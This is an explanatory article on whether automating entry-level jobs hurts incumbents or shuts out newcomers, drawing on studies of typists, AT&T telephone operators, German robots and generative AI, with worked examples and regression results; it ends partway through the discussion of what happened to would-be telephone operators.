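# Automation of entry-level jobs and the later careers of young workers

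## Entry-level jobs, automation and the question in dispute

Entry-level jobs require little prior experience, and people commonly hold them at the start of their working lives or of a profession. Junior programmers, trainee accountants and call-center agents hold such jobs today, as telephone operators and typists did in the twentieth century. Employers have automated entry-level work many times. Since generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) spread through offices after 2022, economists have argued over whether it is automating junior office work too.

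Much of the argument concerns who bears the loss. It may fall on people already in the occupation, whom economists call incumbents, or on newcomers, who are looking for their first job in the occupation or would have entered it if the work had not been automated. Or it may appear years later, as a shortage of the experienced workers whom the entry-level job used to train.

### What an entry-level job provides

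An entry-level job provides pay and a place on a career ladder, the usual sequence of jobs that leads to better-paid or more responsible work. The sociologists Kaufman and Spilerman (1982), in *The Age Structures of Occupations and Jobs*, describe how large industrial firms require service on one rung for promotion to the next, partly because the higher job needs the experience and partly because unions press firms to keep the upper posts for current employees. Anyone who misses the bottom rung of such a ladder has trouble joining it further up. Economists call the entry-level openings on these ladders "ports of entry". Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain that employers use them to screen recruits, teach the firm's own routines and build a pool for promotion.

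Many entry-level jobs don't lead to better ones. Kaufman and Spilerman give the examples of dishwashers and gas station attendants, whose employers spend nothing on training and value experienced workers no more than new ones. Someone who loses a job like that loses the wage and little else, so the number of entry-level jobs lost is a poor measure of the harm.

Young workers also advance by changing employers. *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men* (Topel and Ward, 1988) followed about 10,000 young white American men through Social Security records from 1957 to 1972. The typical man worked for seven employers in his first ten years, about two-thirds of his lifetime total, and pay rises from changing jobs made up about a third of his wage growth in that decade. Among male high school graduates, the first ten years brought 66 percent of lifetime wage growth. These figures are for white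 men in a boom, and the proportions may well differ for other people and later decades. Still, if most of a career's wage growth comes early, a delay in those years can cost a worker a lot of pay.

The third thing is practice. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) likens junior roles to an apprenticeship, in which tasks such as password resets, basic contract review and boilerplate code are worth little individually but together teach the judgment a senior job needs. Economists distinguish codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught, from tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of American payroll records, suggests that AI may replace the "book-learning" of formal education more easily than the tricks that come with experience (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026), which would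 put recent graduates at a disadvantage.

### How an occupation shrinks without dismissals

The number of people in an occupation changes only because some arrive and others leave. Over any period,

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + H_t - S_t,$$

where $E$ is employment, $H$ is hires and $S$ is separations, meaning all departures for whatever reason. (For a single age group there is one more term, since people also grow into the group and out of it.) Separations come in three types in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions*, the guide to the monthly US survey of job turnover: quits; layoffs and discharges; and a remainder that covers retirement, death, disability and transfers to other sites of the same firm.

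Hires and separations are both far larger than the net change in employment. American employers made 63.0 million hires in 2025 and recorded 62.8 million separations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Quits made up 60.6 percent of separations, and layoffs and discharges made up 33.8 percent. Separations averaged 3.3 percent of employment a month, or about 40 percent a year, though some jobs turn over several times in a year and others not at all.

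Suppose an employer has 100 posts in an occupation with turnover of 40 percent a year, so it must hire 40 people a year to keep them all filled. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that internal AT&T memos gave 40 percent as the upper end of annual turnover for telephone operators. Now suppose the employer buys a machine, stops hiring, and dismisses nobody.

| End of year | People leaving that year | People still at work | Hires forgone so far |
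|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 80 |
| 3 | 14 | 22 | 120 |

After three years, 78 of the 100 posts have disappeared without any dismissals. The last column shows the 120 people whom the employer would otherwise have hired. They outnumber the lost posts because some of those posts would have been filled more than once. None of the 120 appears in any count of layoffs, and most will never know that they would have been hired.

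The example slightly overstates how quickly attrition shrinks a workforce. The 40 percent average combines recruits who leave within months and long-serving workers who rarely leave. Topel and Ward found that two-thirds of young men's new jobs ended within a year. Once recruiting stops, the quick leavers run out, so more than 22 workers would still be there after three years.

Whether an employer can rely on attrition depends on how quickly machines replace jobs compared with how quickly people leave. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 5.9 percent of workers in hotels and restaurants and 1.9 percent in finance and insurance left their jobs in December 2025. If those monthly rates held for a year with no hiring, 48 of every 100 posts would still be filled in hotels and restaurants and 79 in finance and insurance. If a machine made 80 of 100 posts redundant overnight, attrition would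 take a little over three years to remove them even at 40 percent a year, and an employer unwilling to wait would have to dismiss people.

The change in employment exactly equals hires minus separations, but this identity does not settle whether hiring or separations contributed more to a fall, because the answer depends on how each is counted. Somebody who starts in January and leaves in February adds one to hires and one to separations but nothing to employment at the end of the quarter. Meng and Chen used two sets of definitions to break down the relative fall in young Americans' employment between 2023 and 2025. When they counted every start and every exit, separations accounted for about four-fifths of the net flow. When they counted only hires still on the payroll at the quarter's end, and only departures from jobs that existed at its start, hiring accounted for about three-fifths.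 The estimates are imprecise, but the reversal comes from the definitions, so researchers using different ones could disagree about which mattered more even with the same records.

### Displacement, reinstatement and three separate questions

When a machine takes over tasks, demand falls for the people who did them, an effect economists call displacement. The opposite effect, reinstatement, raises the demand for labor when new tasks appear, or new uses for old ones. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain changes in employment partly by the balance between the two. They attribute the slow employment growth of the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

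Reinstatement may not help the workers who were displaced. The new tasks may be in a different industry or town, and they may suit a twenty-year-old who has yet to choose an occupation better than a forty-year-old who has spent two decades in one. Employment can therefore recover overall even if it never recovers for one group. It helps to compare the cohort already at work when the machine was introduced with the cohorts that left school afterwards, where a cohort is a group of people who were born, or entered the labor market, in the same years.

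"Does automation hurt young workers?" then breaks up into three questions, and people who argue about it often answer different ones.

One question is whether jobs disappear through less hiring or more dismissals. A hiring freeze protects current employees at the expense of applicants, while layoffs hurt people who already have jobs. Meng and Chen stress that either can produce the same fall in employment.

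Another question is who earns less over a career, and for how long. The channel does not settle this. A dismissed clerk who finds an equal post next month loses very little. A school-leaver who would have become a telephone operator but becomes a secretary at similar pay enters a different occupation without harm to their career. But if the only opening is a job with no prospect of promotion, missing out on the operator job may lead to scarring, a lasting loss of earnings or position after a bad start. The hiring figures in the table above would be the same whether all 120 missing hires found comparable jobs or all of them were scarred.

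How automation affects expertise is a separate question from both. Suppose a law firm keeps hiring graduates at the same salary but gives the contract review to software. No graduate has lost a job or pay, but they may be learning less than their predecessors did. Now suppose the firm stops hiring, and the graduates it would have hired do well in other lines of work. Their careers have not suffered, but the firm will have nobody to promote in ten years. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a study of managers' hiring choices, ends with the question of how firms will develop the experienced workers they still value.

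The distinction also matters for remedies. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) discusses earlier economic models in which automation raises output immediately but can lower the welfare of later generations, and in which the gains are large enough that transfers between generations could leave everyone better off. Money can make up for lost income, but it is much less clear that it can make up for lost practice, since paying a 45-year-old does not give her the twenty years of contract review she missed.

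Economists have drawn three rival views from past episodes of automation. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is 'Getting Old'*, set out the view that occupations contract mainly by hiring fewer young people, so automation shuts newcomers out while incumbents grow old in their jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross defend the view that incumbents lose most, because they have the least time to adjust, and that newcomers find other work. The third view is that the outcome depends on demand. If automation makes a service cheaper and customers buy enough more of it, the occupation can go on hiring even though each unit of the service needs less labor.

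### How to tell automation from other causes

Employment in an occupation can fall for many reasons, so a decline alone doesn't show which of these views is right. The standard tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a place or group that automation has reached with the change over the same years in one that it has not. In a hypothetical example, 50 of every 100 young women work in each of two towns in 1920. By 1930, one town has switched to dial telephones and 53 work, while the other has kept its operators and 55 work. A before-and-after comparison in the first town would suggest that the dial did not reduce employment. The difference between the two changes, $(53-50)-(55-50)=-2$, suggests that it reduced employment by two jobs per hundred young women.

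That subtraction relies on the assumption of parallel trends. According to *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), this means that without the treatment, the average gap between the two groups would have stayed constant. Researchers cannot observe this because the treatment happened, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Feigenbaum and Gross did so for 2,846 American cities, 261 of which switched to dial by 1940, each at its own date. Staggered dates help separate the effects of dial from those of a national slump, which hits all cities at once. But the classical method can compare cities that switched late with cities that switched early, which distorts the estimate if the early cities are still adjusting. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) lists several newer estimators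 that economists have designed for this case.

Generative AI became available nearly everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare cities by switchover date. Instead, they mostly compare occupations or industries by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work current AI could do or is already used for. If young workers' employment falls in highly exposed jobs and holds up elsewhere, AI is a plausible cause. But exposed jobs have other traits in common, such as a tendency to be jobs that people can do from home. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring shrinks after accounting for remote work.

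Recessions raise the same difficulty. Meng and Chen also compared young workers with those aged 35 to 44, to see whether exposed industries had lost young people in particular. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in those industries fell by about 16 percent relative to the other groups. Meng and Chen then repeated the calculation for the same industries in the downturns that began in 2001 and 2008, long before employers could buy AI chatbots, and found relative falls of about 15 and 18 percent. AI remains a possible cause of the recent fall because the episodes differ in one respect. The exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier downturns, whereas in the recent one older workers' employment held steady or rose slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll figures started much of the current debate, call their own findings "early, descriptive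 indicators" and do not offer them as causal estimates. Meng and Chen argue that to get further, researchers need individual employers' records of whom they recruited, replaced and let go, matched to when each employer began to use AI.

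## The view that newcomers are shut out: typists and other shrinking occupations

An employer that needs fewer people in an occupation often finds it cheaper to stop hiring than to dismiss anyone. Experienced workers know the job, and the firm has already paid them while they learned it. Dismissing them may mean paying severance, quarrelling with the union and losing the goodwill of the remaining staff, while turning away applicants costs almost nothing.

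A declining occupation can also lose its young workers through workers' own choices, even if employers turn none of them away. Skill in one occupation is worth less in another, so, as Autor and Dorn point out, older workers have a reason to stay in the occupation and younger ones have a reason not to enter it.

If this account is right, the average age of workers in an occupation should rise as it shrinks, most of the decline should come from fewer people entering, and those already in the job should fare fairly well. Economists have tested all three predictions, but they know much less about what later happened to the people who never got in.

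### Do shrinking occupations get older?

Autor and Dorn divided all American employment into 330 occupations and compared 1980 with 2005. For each occupation $j$ they took the change in its workers' average age and the change in its share of total employment, in percentage points, and fitted a line:

$$\Delta \text{age}_j = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta \text{share}_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.78 (standard error 0.18). The whole workforce aged by 3.3 years over the period, as the baby boomers reached middle age, and an occupation whose share of total employment fell by one percentage point aged by a further 0.78 years. Young workers account for most of the difference. In such an occupation, the share of workers aged 16 to 29 fell by 2.7 points more than average, and the shares of the middle and oldest groups rose to match.

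One percentage point is a very large loss, though. With 330 occupations, the average one holds about 0.3 percent of employment, so most could not lose a full point even if they disappeared. The relationship is solid but modest for a typical occupation. For one that lost a tenth of a point, the line predicts about one extra month of aging.

Autor and Dorn scored each occupation by how much of its work was routine (following precise, well-understood procedures) relative to how much was manual. Six of the ten highest-scoring occupations were clerical and accounting jobs. In occupations one standard deviation above the mean on this score, workers' average age rose about half a year more than in the rest, and the gap barely narrowed after allowing for how much each occupation had shrunk.

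Average age is an ambiguous sign, however. Imagine an office of 100 typists, of whom thirty are 25 years old, fifty are 42 and twenty are 60, for an average of 40.5. If fifteen of the youngest leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to 43.2. It rises by the same amount if the firm dismisses those fifteen under a last-in, first-out rule. Any losers in the first case are people who were never hired, while in the second they are young workers who already had jobs. Economists face the same ambiguity when they look for effects of AI by comparing workers in their early twenties with older colleagues.

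### The typing pool

In the decades after 1945, many large offices put their typists in a typing pool, a room where a supervisor handed out drafts that other employees had dictated or written by hand. The job required little more than a typing course, so it was a common first job for young women. Before 1940, typing had also employed young women who would otherwise have become telephone operators. Much of the work was retyping, since a change to one paragraph could mean redoing the whole page.

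Word processors took over the retyping first. IBM began selling a typewriter that stored text on magnetic tape in 1964, and by the late 1970s firms such as Wang Laboratories were selling machines with screens, on which a typist could correct a line before printing anything. Offices then needed fewer typists for the same number of pages, but somebody still had to type the text in. Many typists became known as "word processors", and American statisticians still count "word processors and typists" as one occupation.

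The personal computer then put the same functions on the manager's desk during the 1980s and 1990s. Managers who could draft and correct a letter alone had little reason to send it to a typing pool. This second step differed from the first because people still did the typing, but they worked in other occupations. The number of typists could therefore collapse while office workers were probably typing more than ever.

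Secretaries typed too, but they also answered the telephone, kept the diary, arranged meetings and dealt with visitors, and word processors did not replace those tasks. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022), a study of Swedish careers that relies partly on American job counts, uses the two occupations to show why narrow occupational categories matter, since typists' employment fell sharply while secretaries' grew. In an earlier draft, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2018) wrote that typists had "nearly vanished". A school-leaver of 1985 who could type therefore faced a shrinking occupation, but a related one was still adding jobs.

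The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*, a table revised in August 2026, ranks word processors and typists first. They held 40,400 jobs in 2025, about one American job in 4,200, and the projection for 2035 is 26,500, a fall of 34 percent. The count covers people whose occupation is typing, not everyone who types at work. Data entry keyers are listed separately, with 131,800 jobs. The table's note excluding the self-employed applies to the wage column, not the job counts.

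For a longer comparison, Edin and colleagues matched the 1986–87 edition of the Bureau's career guide, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, with the 2018–19 edition and calculated how employment in each occupation changed between 1984 and 2016. The older edition described 401 occupations, which held about 80 percent of American jobs. If an occupation had no successor in the newer edition, they recorded a fall of 100 percent. The change is harder to see in Sweden. The 1985 census distinguished about 1,400 occupations, but the classification that statisticians used from 1996 had only 172. It was more likely to fold small, shrunken occupations into larger ones, so an occupation can disappear from the statistics while people still work in it.

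These job counts don't include workers' ages, so they can't show whether typists became older on average as their numbers fell, though the general result for routine clerical work suggests that they did. Even a census, which can identify people who were typists in 1985, can't identify the 18-year-olds who would have become typists without the word processor. Neither Autor and Dorn nor Edin and colleagues followed would-be typists individually.

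### Fewer arrivals or more departures

To find out whether occupations shrink because fewer people come in or because more go out, economists have to watch people move. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, did this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of American households. It interviews the same address in consecutive months, so the researchers could see who changed position from one month to the next between 1976 and 2012. They put every person in one of ten states, such as working in a routine manual job, unemployed after a routine manual job, or outside the labor force. If $s_t$ lists the share of the population in each state and $\rho_t$ contains the monthly rates of movement between them, then

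$$s_{t+1} = \rho_t\, s_t.$$

Using this equation, they held one rate at its level before routine work began to decline, let all the others change as they actually did, and calculated how much smaller the decline would have been. The share of people aged 16 to 75 in routine jobs fell from a peak of 36.1 percent to 27.0 percent by the end of 2012.

| Rate held at its earlier level | Part of the fall avoided by early 2007 | Part of the fall avoided by end of 2012 |
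|---|---|---|
| From unemployment into routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| From outside the labor force into routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| From routine jobs to outside the labor force | 12% | 0% |
| All three together | 34% | 64% |

Changes in the rate at which people moved from routine jobs into unemployment had almost no effect on the decline in routine employment. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers wrote that changes in quits and dismissals explain very little of it. Most of the decline came from people not getting into routine jobs. The researchers also found that the aging and better schooling of the population explain at most 30 percent of the fall in routine manual jobs and less than 10 percent of the fall in routine office and sales jobs. When they held the rates at their old levels only for 16- to 34-year-olds, they recovered much of the lost employment that they had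 recovered by doing so for everyone. Equitable Growth's *A polarized future for our labor market?* reports that the Federal Reserve economist Christopher Smith reached a similar conclusion about young people and middle-skill jobs.

This is the best evidence that occupations shrink at the point of entry, but the people who did not get in include more than newcomers. About half of the effect of unemployment in the table comes from people whose previous job was in the same kind of routine work. In the late 1970s, 23 percent of unemployed routine manual workers found another such job within a month. In 2009–2012, only 14 percent did. The rate for office and sales workers halved, from 16 to 8 percent, while the rate for unemployed people from non-routine jobs fell only about three points. A machinist who loses his job at 33 and can't find another one counts as a missing arrival in these figures,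 although he is an incumbent in the ordinary sense. The age group also includes experienced workers, since a 34-year-old may have worked for sixteen years.

The timing also fits office work less well than factory work. Routine office and sales employment fell only from 18.2 to 17.1 percent of the population between its peak around 1990 and early 2007, and changes in the rate at which people entered these jobs explain almost none of that decline. In the 1990s some groups of unemployed people were more likely to find such a job than in the 1980s. The entry rate fell steeply only after the recession that ended in 2009. The data for this broad category before 2009 therefore give little support to the view that computers had been shutting young people out of office work since 1980. Typists are a small part of the category and began to disappear earlier, so their history may well have been different.

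### Young Germans and industrial robots

The German evidence separates newcomers from incumbents more cleanly. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used social security records covering nearly every private-sector job to distinguish people who already worked in manufacturing in 1994 from those who first entered the labor market later. They studied industrial robots, which firms can reprogram to weld, paint or assemble without an operator.

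There were no counts of robots by district, so the researchers predicted them. For each of 402 districts, they combined the national growth in robots per worker in each industry with the district's mix of industries in 1994, which gives a district full of car plants a higher figure than one full of offices. German firms might also have bought robots because business was good, which would confuse cause and effect, so the researchers used robot purchases by the same industries in seven other European countries to isolate the growth that came from better technology.

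Robots did not reduce total employment in these areas. Manufacturing lost jobs, and services gained about as many. Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing employment growth between 1994 and 2014 by 0.47 percentage points, which the researchers divided among groups of workers:

| Group | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers of 1994, still at the same plant | +0.17 |
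| Manufacturing workers of 1994, at another manufacturing plant | −0.25 |
| People who entered the labor market after 1994 | −0.25 |
| Others who would have moved into manufacturing | −0.14 |

The two lines for incumbents almost cancel out, leaving a loss of 0.08. Newcomers account for slightly more than half of the total. *Adjusting to Robots*, an earlier draft, attributed the loss "solely" to fewer new jobs for young entrants, but by 2021 the researchers had changed this to "mostly". The margins of error are wide. With their more cautious method, the standard error for young entrants is 0.14, so the estimate of −0.25 is less than two standard errors from zero.

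Incumbents did well mainly because their employers gave them other work. Three-quarters of the increase in workers staying at the same plant came from those who changed occupation there, and on average the new occupations paid better and involved less routine work. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings and didn't easily recover.

Dauth and colleagues also tested whether protection from dismissal explains who bears the loss, by comparing areas of the country with more and fewer union members in 1993. Robots raised the number of incumbents who stayed at their original plant, and the effect was twice as large in the strongly unionized areas (+0.26 percentage points, against +0.13 elsewhere, for each extra robot per thousand workers). Young people also fared better in those areas, although they should have fared worse if employers were protecting incumbents at their expense. Entrants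 accounted for −0.13 in the strongly unionized areas and −0.42 in the others. This difference is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers acknowledge that the two sets of areas may differ in other ways, but it still counts against the argument that dismissal costs shut newcomers out. Perhaps the strongly unionized areas lost less factory work overall, which left more of it for everybody.

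Expanding services in these areas took on enough young people to more than make up for the missing factory jobs. In areas with more robots, a larger share of the under-30s held university degrees and a smaller share had completed apprenticeships. For an average area, which gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers, the estimates imply that the share of young workers with degrees was about half a percentage point higher. The researchers think the overall effect on the young might even have been positive in the long run.

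### How the people already inside fared

The remaining prediction, that incumbents lose little, can be checked directly with Swedish records. Edin and colleagues added up the 1986 to 2013 earnings of people who were working in 1985 and aged 25 to 36. They called an occupation "declining" if employment in the matching American occupations had fallen by more than 25 percent since the mid-1980s. They used American figures because the categories were finer and because Swedish figures would have come from the same labor market whose earnings they wanted to explain. Thirteen percent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined by this measure.

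They then compared these workers with others of the same sex, age, schooling, county and earnings in 1985. Over the next 28 years, those in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less and worked about six months less. When the researchers also compared workers in similar occupations and industries, the gap shrank to about 2 percent of earnings and two months of work. The version published in the *Economic Journal* (Edin and colleagues 2023) gives the same range of 2 to 5 percent. The researchers regard it as an upper limit, because workers in other occupations probably gained from the new technology, which widens the gap without making anyone in a declining occupation worse off.

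Workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost more than the average, at 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of work. The simplest economic theory of job choice, in which people move freely to whatever pays them best, predicts the reverse. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with typists who become cashiers. The worst typists would have been poor cashiers as well, so they lose little by moving. The best typists should lose most, because they give up a rare skill and will rarely be equally good cashiers. The data make sense if changing occupation itself brings losses, and these are smaller for people who are good at the new job, perhaps because they find work sooner. Weaker workers then get stuck in the shrinking occupation or spend longer unemployed. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time, and retraining for a little under a tenth.

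These losses are generally smaller than those that economists find after mass layoffs. Edin and colleagues note that employers can manage an occupation's decline partly through retirement and reduced hiring, which lets people change jobs without a period out of work. If so, the same policy limits losses for workers already in the occupation and keeps newcomers out.

Declining occupations also lost their existing workers faster than other occupations did, which is a problem for the view that incumbents stay on as they age. Only 29 percent of the whole sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013. People who had started in a declining occupation were 14 percentage points less likely to have stayed, or 4.5 points less likely in the strictest comparison. The people in this sample were young enough in 1985 to start again, and many may have limited their losses by leaving.

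Sweden's strong unions and generous retraining may have helped limit the losses. Losses in American data were similarly modest, though less precisely estimated, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to Sweden. A more serious limit for the present question is that the sample excludes everyone under 25, because people that young were less likely to have settled on an occupation. The estimated loss of 2 to 5 percent therefore applies to workers already in the occupation, and showing that newcomers lose more would require a comparable estimate for them.

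### Where the missing newcomers went

Autor and Dorn come closest to providing one, and their answer depends on schooling. They compared 722 local labor markets that began each period with different shares of routine jobs, and looked at where people of each age were working at the end of it. The table shows the extra change in an area where the share of employment in routine jobs started ten percentage points higher, about the gap between a highly routine area and a much less routine one. "College" means at least one year of college. The better-paid non-routine jobs were mostly professional and technical, and the worse-paid ones were mostly service and laboring jobs.

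| Workers | Routine jobs | Better-paid non-routine jobs | Worse-paid non-routine jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| College, aged 16–29 | −1.8 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| College, aged 30–54 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| College, aged 55–64 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| No college, aged 16–29 | −4.6 | +0.4 | +4.2 |
| No college, aged 30–54 | −2.8 | −0.9 | +3.7 |
| No college, aged 55–64 | −2.3 | −1.9 | +4.2 |

*Change in the percentage of each group's workers, over a decade or, for 2000–2005, five years.*

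Routine work shrank fastest among the young, as the shut-out view predicts. But young people with some college mostly ended up in better jobs than the ones that had disappeared, so being kept out of routine work seems to have been lucky for them. Older college workers ended up in worse jobs. Among young people without college, service and laboring jobs replaced nearly all the lost routine jobs, and these paid about 20 percent less than routine work in 1980.

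The later American studies reach a similar conclusion for the less educated. *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2016) traces most of the decline in routine work to a few demographic groups, and finds that the same groups account for a substantial part of the growth in low-wage manual work and in the number of people without jobs. *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (Cortes, 2019) identifies these groups as men with little education and women with an intermediate level of education. Automation may not be the main reason, however. In Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu's model of the labor market, advances in automation technology alone explained a relatively small part of these changes.

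Getting a job in a shrinking occupation was not always an advantage, either. Cortes finds that men who stayed in routine jobs had slower long-run wage growth than men who left, including those who left for lower-skill manual work. If the same is true of people choosing a first job, some newcomers who could not get routine jobs may have had faster wage growth elsewhere.

Studies that compare age groups at different dates can't settle whether being shut out of an occupation harmed young people's later careers. Someone aged 25 in 1980 was 50 in 2005, so Autor and Dorn counted that person in a different age group. The 60-year-olds in worse-paid jobs in 2005 had been 35 in 1980, so the table doesn't show that any particular older worker moved down. Autor and Dorn acknowledge that they did not trace how birth cohorts moved between occupations as they aged, and Cortes and colleagues likewise left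 entry wages and later careers to future research. There is good evidence that shrinking occupations take in fewer young people, but these studies don't show that the same people were earning less at forty than they would have otherwise. To find out, researchers would need to follow school-leavers for years from places where the entry-level job had disappeared and compare them with school-leavers from places where it had not.

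## The view that incumbents lose and newcomers adapt: telephone operators

American telephone exchanges allow something close to that comparison. From 1919, AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, replaced its operators with dial equipment city by city. In the same year, a sixteen-year-old could apply for a switchboard job in one town but not in another ten miles away. Feigenbaum and Gross compared such towns to see what happened to young women who came too late for the job. They also traced thousands of women who were already operators when the dial equipment arrived. Their evidence that existing operators lost the most is stronger than their evidence that newcomers found other work, and some of the operators who lost were teenagers.

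### A job at the switchboard

Before telephones had dials, a caller lifted the handset and told an operator, almost always a woman, which number to connect (Price, *Goodbye, Operator*, 2019). Every subscriber's line ended at a switchboard in the local exchange, and the operator joined two lines by plugging a wire into the right jack. An exchange typically served up to 10,000 subscribers.

Operators' work got harder as the telephone network grew. Among $N$ subscribers there are $N(N-1)/2$ possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. Operators had more positions to learn, each call passed through more operators, and the cost of connecting calls rose quickly in large cities.

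Telephone companies wanted high school graduates with good eyesight, clear handwriting, a pleasing voice and a steady temper, and preferred those who lived with their families. The job paid about as well as typing, and former operators remembered it as better paid and more interesting than factory work. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Nine in ten operators were white women born in the United States, and the study's estimates for newcomers cover only women from that group.

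In 1920, about 4 percent of the nearly three million young white American-born women who had jobs were telephone operators. Because so many left each year, far more women held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7 percent of white American-born women born around 1900 did so between 1910 and 1940.

### AT&T's switch to dial

Inventors had built automatic switching equipment by the early 1890s. Turning a dial sent electrical pulses down the line, and these moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the right telephone. AT&T began testing such equipment in 1902 but found that it cost more and performed worse than operators. In 1917 the company's engineers recommended it for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by up to 80 percent. Dial service covered 32 percent of AT&T's telephones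 by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last exchange switched to dial in 1978.

Each changeover took two or three years to prepare. The local company had to get regulators' approval, install the equipment, hand out new telephones and print new directories. Workers then made the change in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the old switchboards and connecting the new machines.

Dial equipment replaced the simplest part of the job, connecting local calls. Long-distance calls, directory inquiries and emergencies still needed operators, and because these tasks were harder, the companies kept experienced women for them. In 1930 the telephone industry had 182,000 operators, about 108,000 of them white American-born women aged 16 to 25. By 1940 that group had shrunk to about 42,000, while the number of other operators had grown from 74,000 to 110,000. Some of the workforce's aging probably reflects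 women staying on after they married, since the married share of operators rose from 23 to 40 percent.

On these totals alone, telephone operation seems to fit the shut-out view closely. The occupation stopped taking in young women, and its workforce aged. The total number of operators later recovered, and AT&T's peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, according to *Telephone Operators*, an article on ETHW, a wiki for the history of engineering. But national totals combine cities that had switched with cities that had not, so they can't show what happened to individual operators in the cities that switched.

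### Using the dates of the switch

AT&T's regional companies decided separately when to switch each exchange to dial, and nobody kept a national list. Feigenbaum and Gross found dates for 164 large American cities in an internal document from 1937. For the rest, they read more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers nearly always announced the day readers had to start dialing.

The study focuses on cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because in larger cities the companies switched exchanges to dial one at a time over many years. That left 2,845 cities, including the 261 that had switched by 1940. Similar towns often switched at very different dates. In Massachusetts, Lawrence switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

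The main estimates for newcomers come from censuses taken every ten years from 1910 to 1940. For city $i$, age $j$ and census year $t$, Feigenbaum and Gross fitted

$$Y_{ijt} = \beta\,\text{Post}_{it} + \zeta_{ij} + \eta_{jt} + \phi X_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

$Y$ is an outcome such as the percentage of young women with jobs, and $\text{Post}$ equals one if the city has already switched. The term $\zeta_{ij}$ controls for permanent differences specific to women of that age in that city, and $\eta_{jt}$ controls for nationwide changes among women of that age. $X$ allows for separate trends in larger and smaller cities, because larger cities switched earlier and high school attendance was rising faster in them, which lowered teenage employment for reasons unrelated to telephones. $\beta$ is the effect of the switch.

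More than 90% of the cities never switched during the period, which limits the bias from comparing early and late switchers. Three newer estimators designed for staggered dates gave consistent results.

AT&T may have automated its exchanges where young women were scarce. If so, women who could no longer become operators would have found other work easily, and the study would understate the harm that automation does elsewhere. The published article attributes the switch mainly to the technical limits of manual exchanges, but Feigenbaum and Gross's slides on an earlier version of the study, *Automation and the Future of Young Workers* (2021), also list rising operator wages and a shrinking supply of qualified applicants among AT&T's motives. Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for the job growth that each city could expect from its mix of industries, and the results did not change. They also found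 that employment rates in cities about to switch had not been moving differently from those in other cities. These checks make it less likely that a local labor shortage explains the findings, though they can't exclude a shortage that only the telephone company noticed.

### What happened to newcomers

After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent and stayed down. As a share of all young women in the group, employed or not, operators fell by 0.66 percentage points. The share with any job barely changed, rising by 0.03 points with a standard error of 0.43. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no significant change in the shares who were married or in school, so newcomers do not appear to have turned to marriage or school instead of work.

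The types of jobs they held did change. The table shows how the distribution of working women across occupations shifted after a switch.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 | Ages 16–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 | −1.51 |
| Restaurant work | +1.20 | +0.44 | +0.81 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlor work | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
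| Sales clerk | +0.18 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Office machine operator | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Other office clerk | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.26 |

*Change in the percentage of working white American-born women in each occupation, in percentage points.*

Restaurant and secretarial work together gained 1.33 points, nearly as much as telephone operation lost. If the would-be operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, secretarial work would have gained only 0.18 points and restaurant work 0.06, so something other than size drew young women to these two occupations.

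Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up in restaurant work. In the slides, which divide the ages more finely, secretarial work gained 0.9 points and restaurant work 0.6 among women aged 19 to 22, while those aged 16 to 18 moved mainly into low-skill service jobs.

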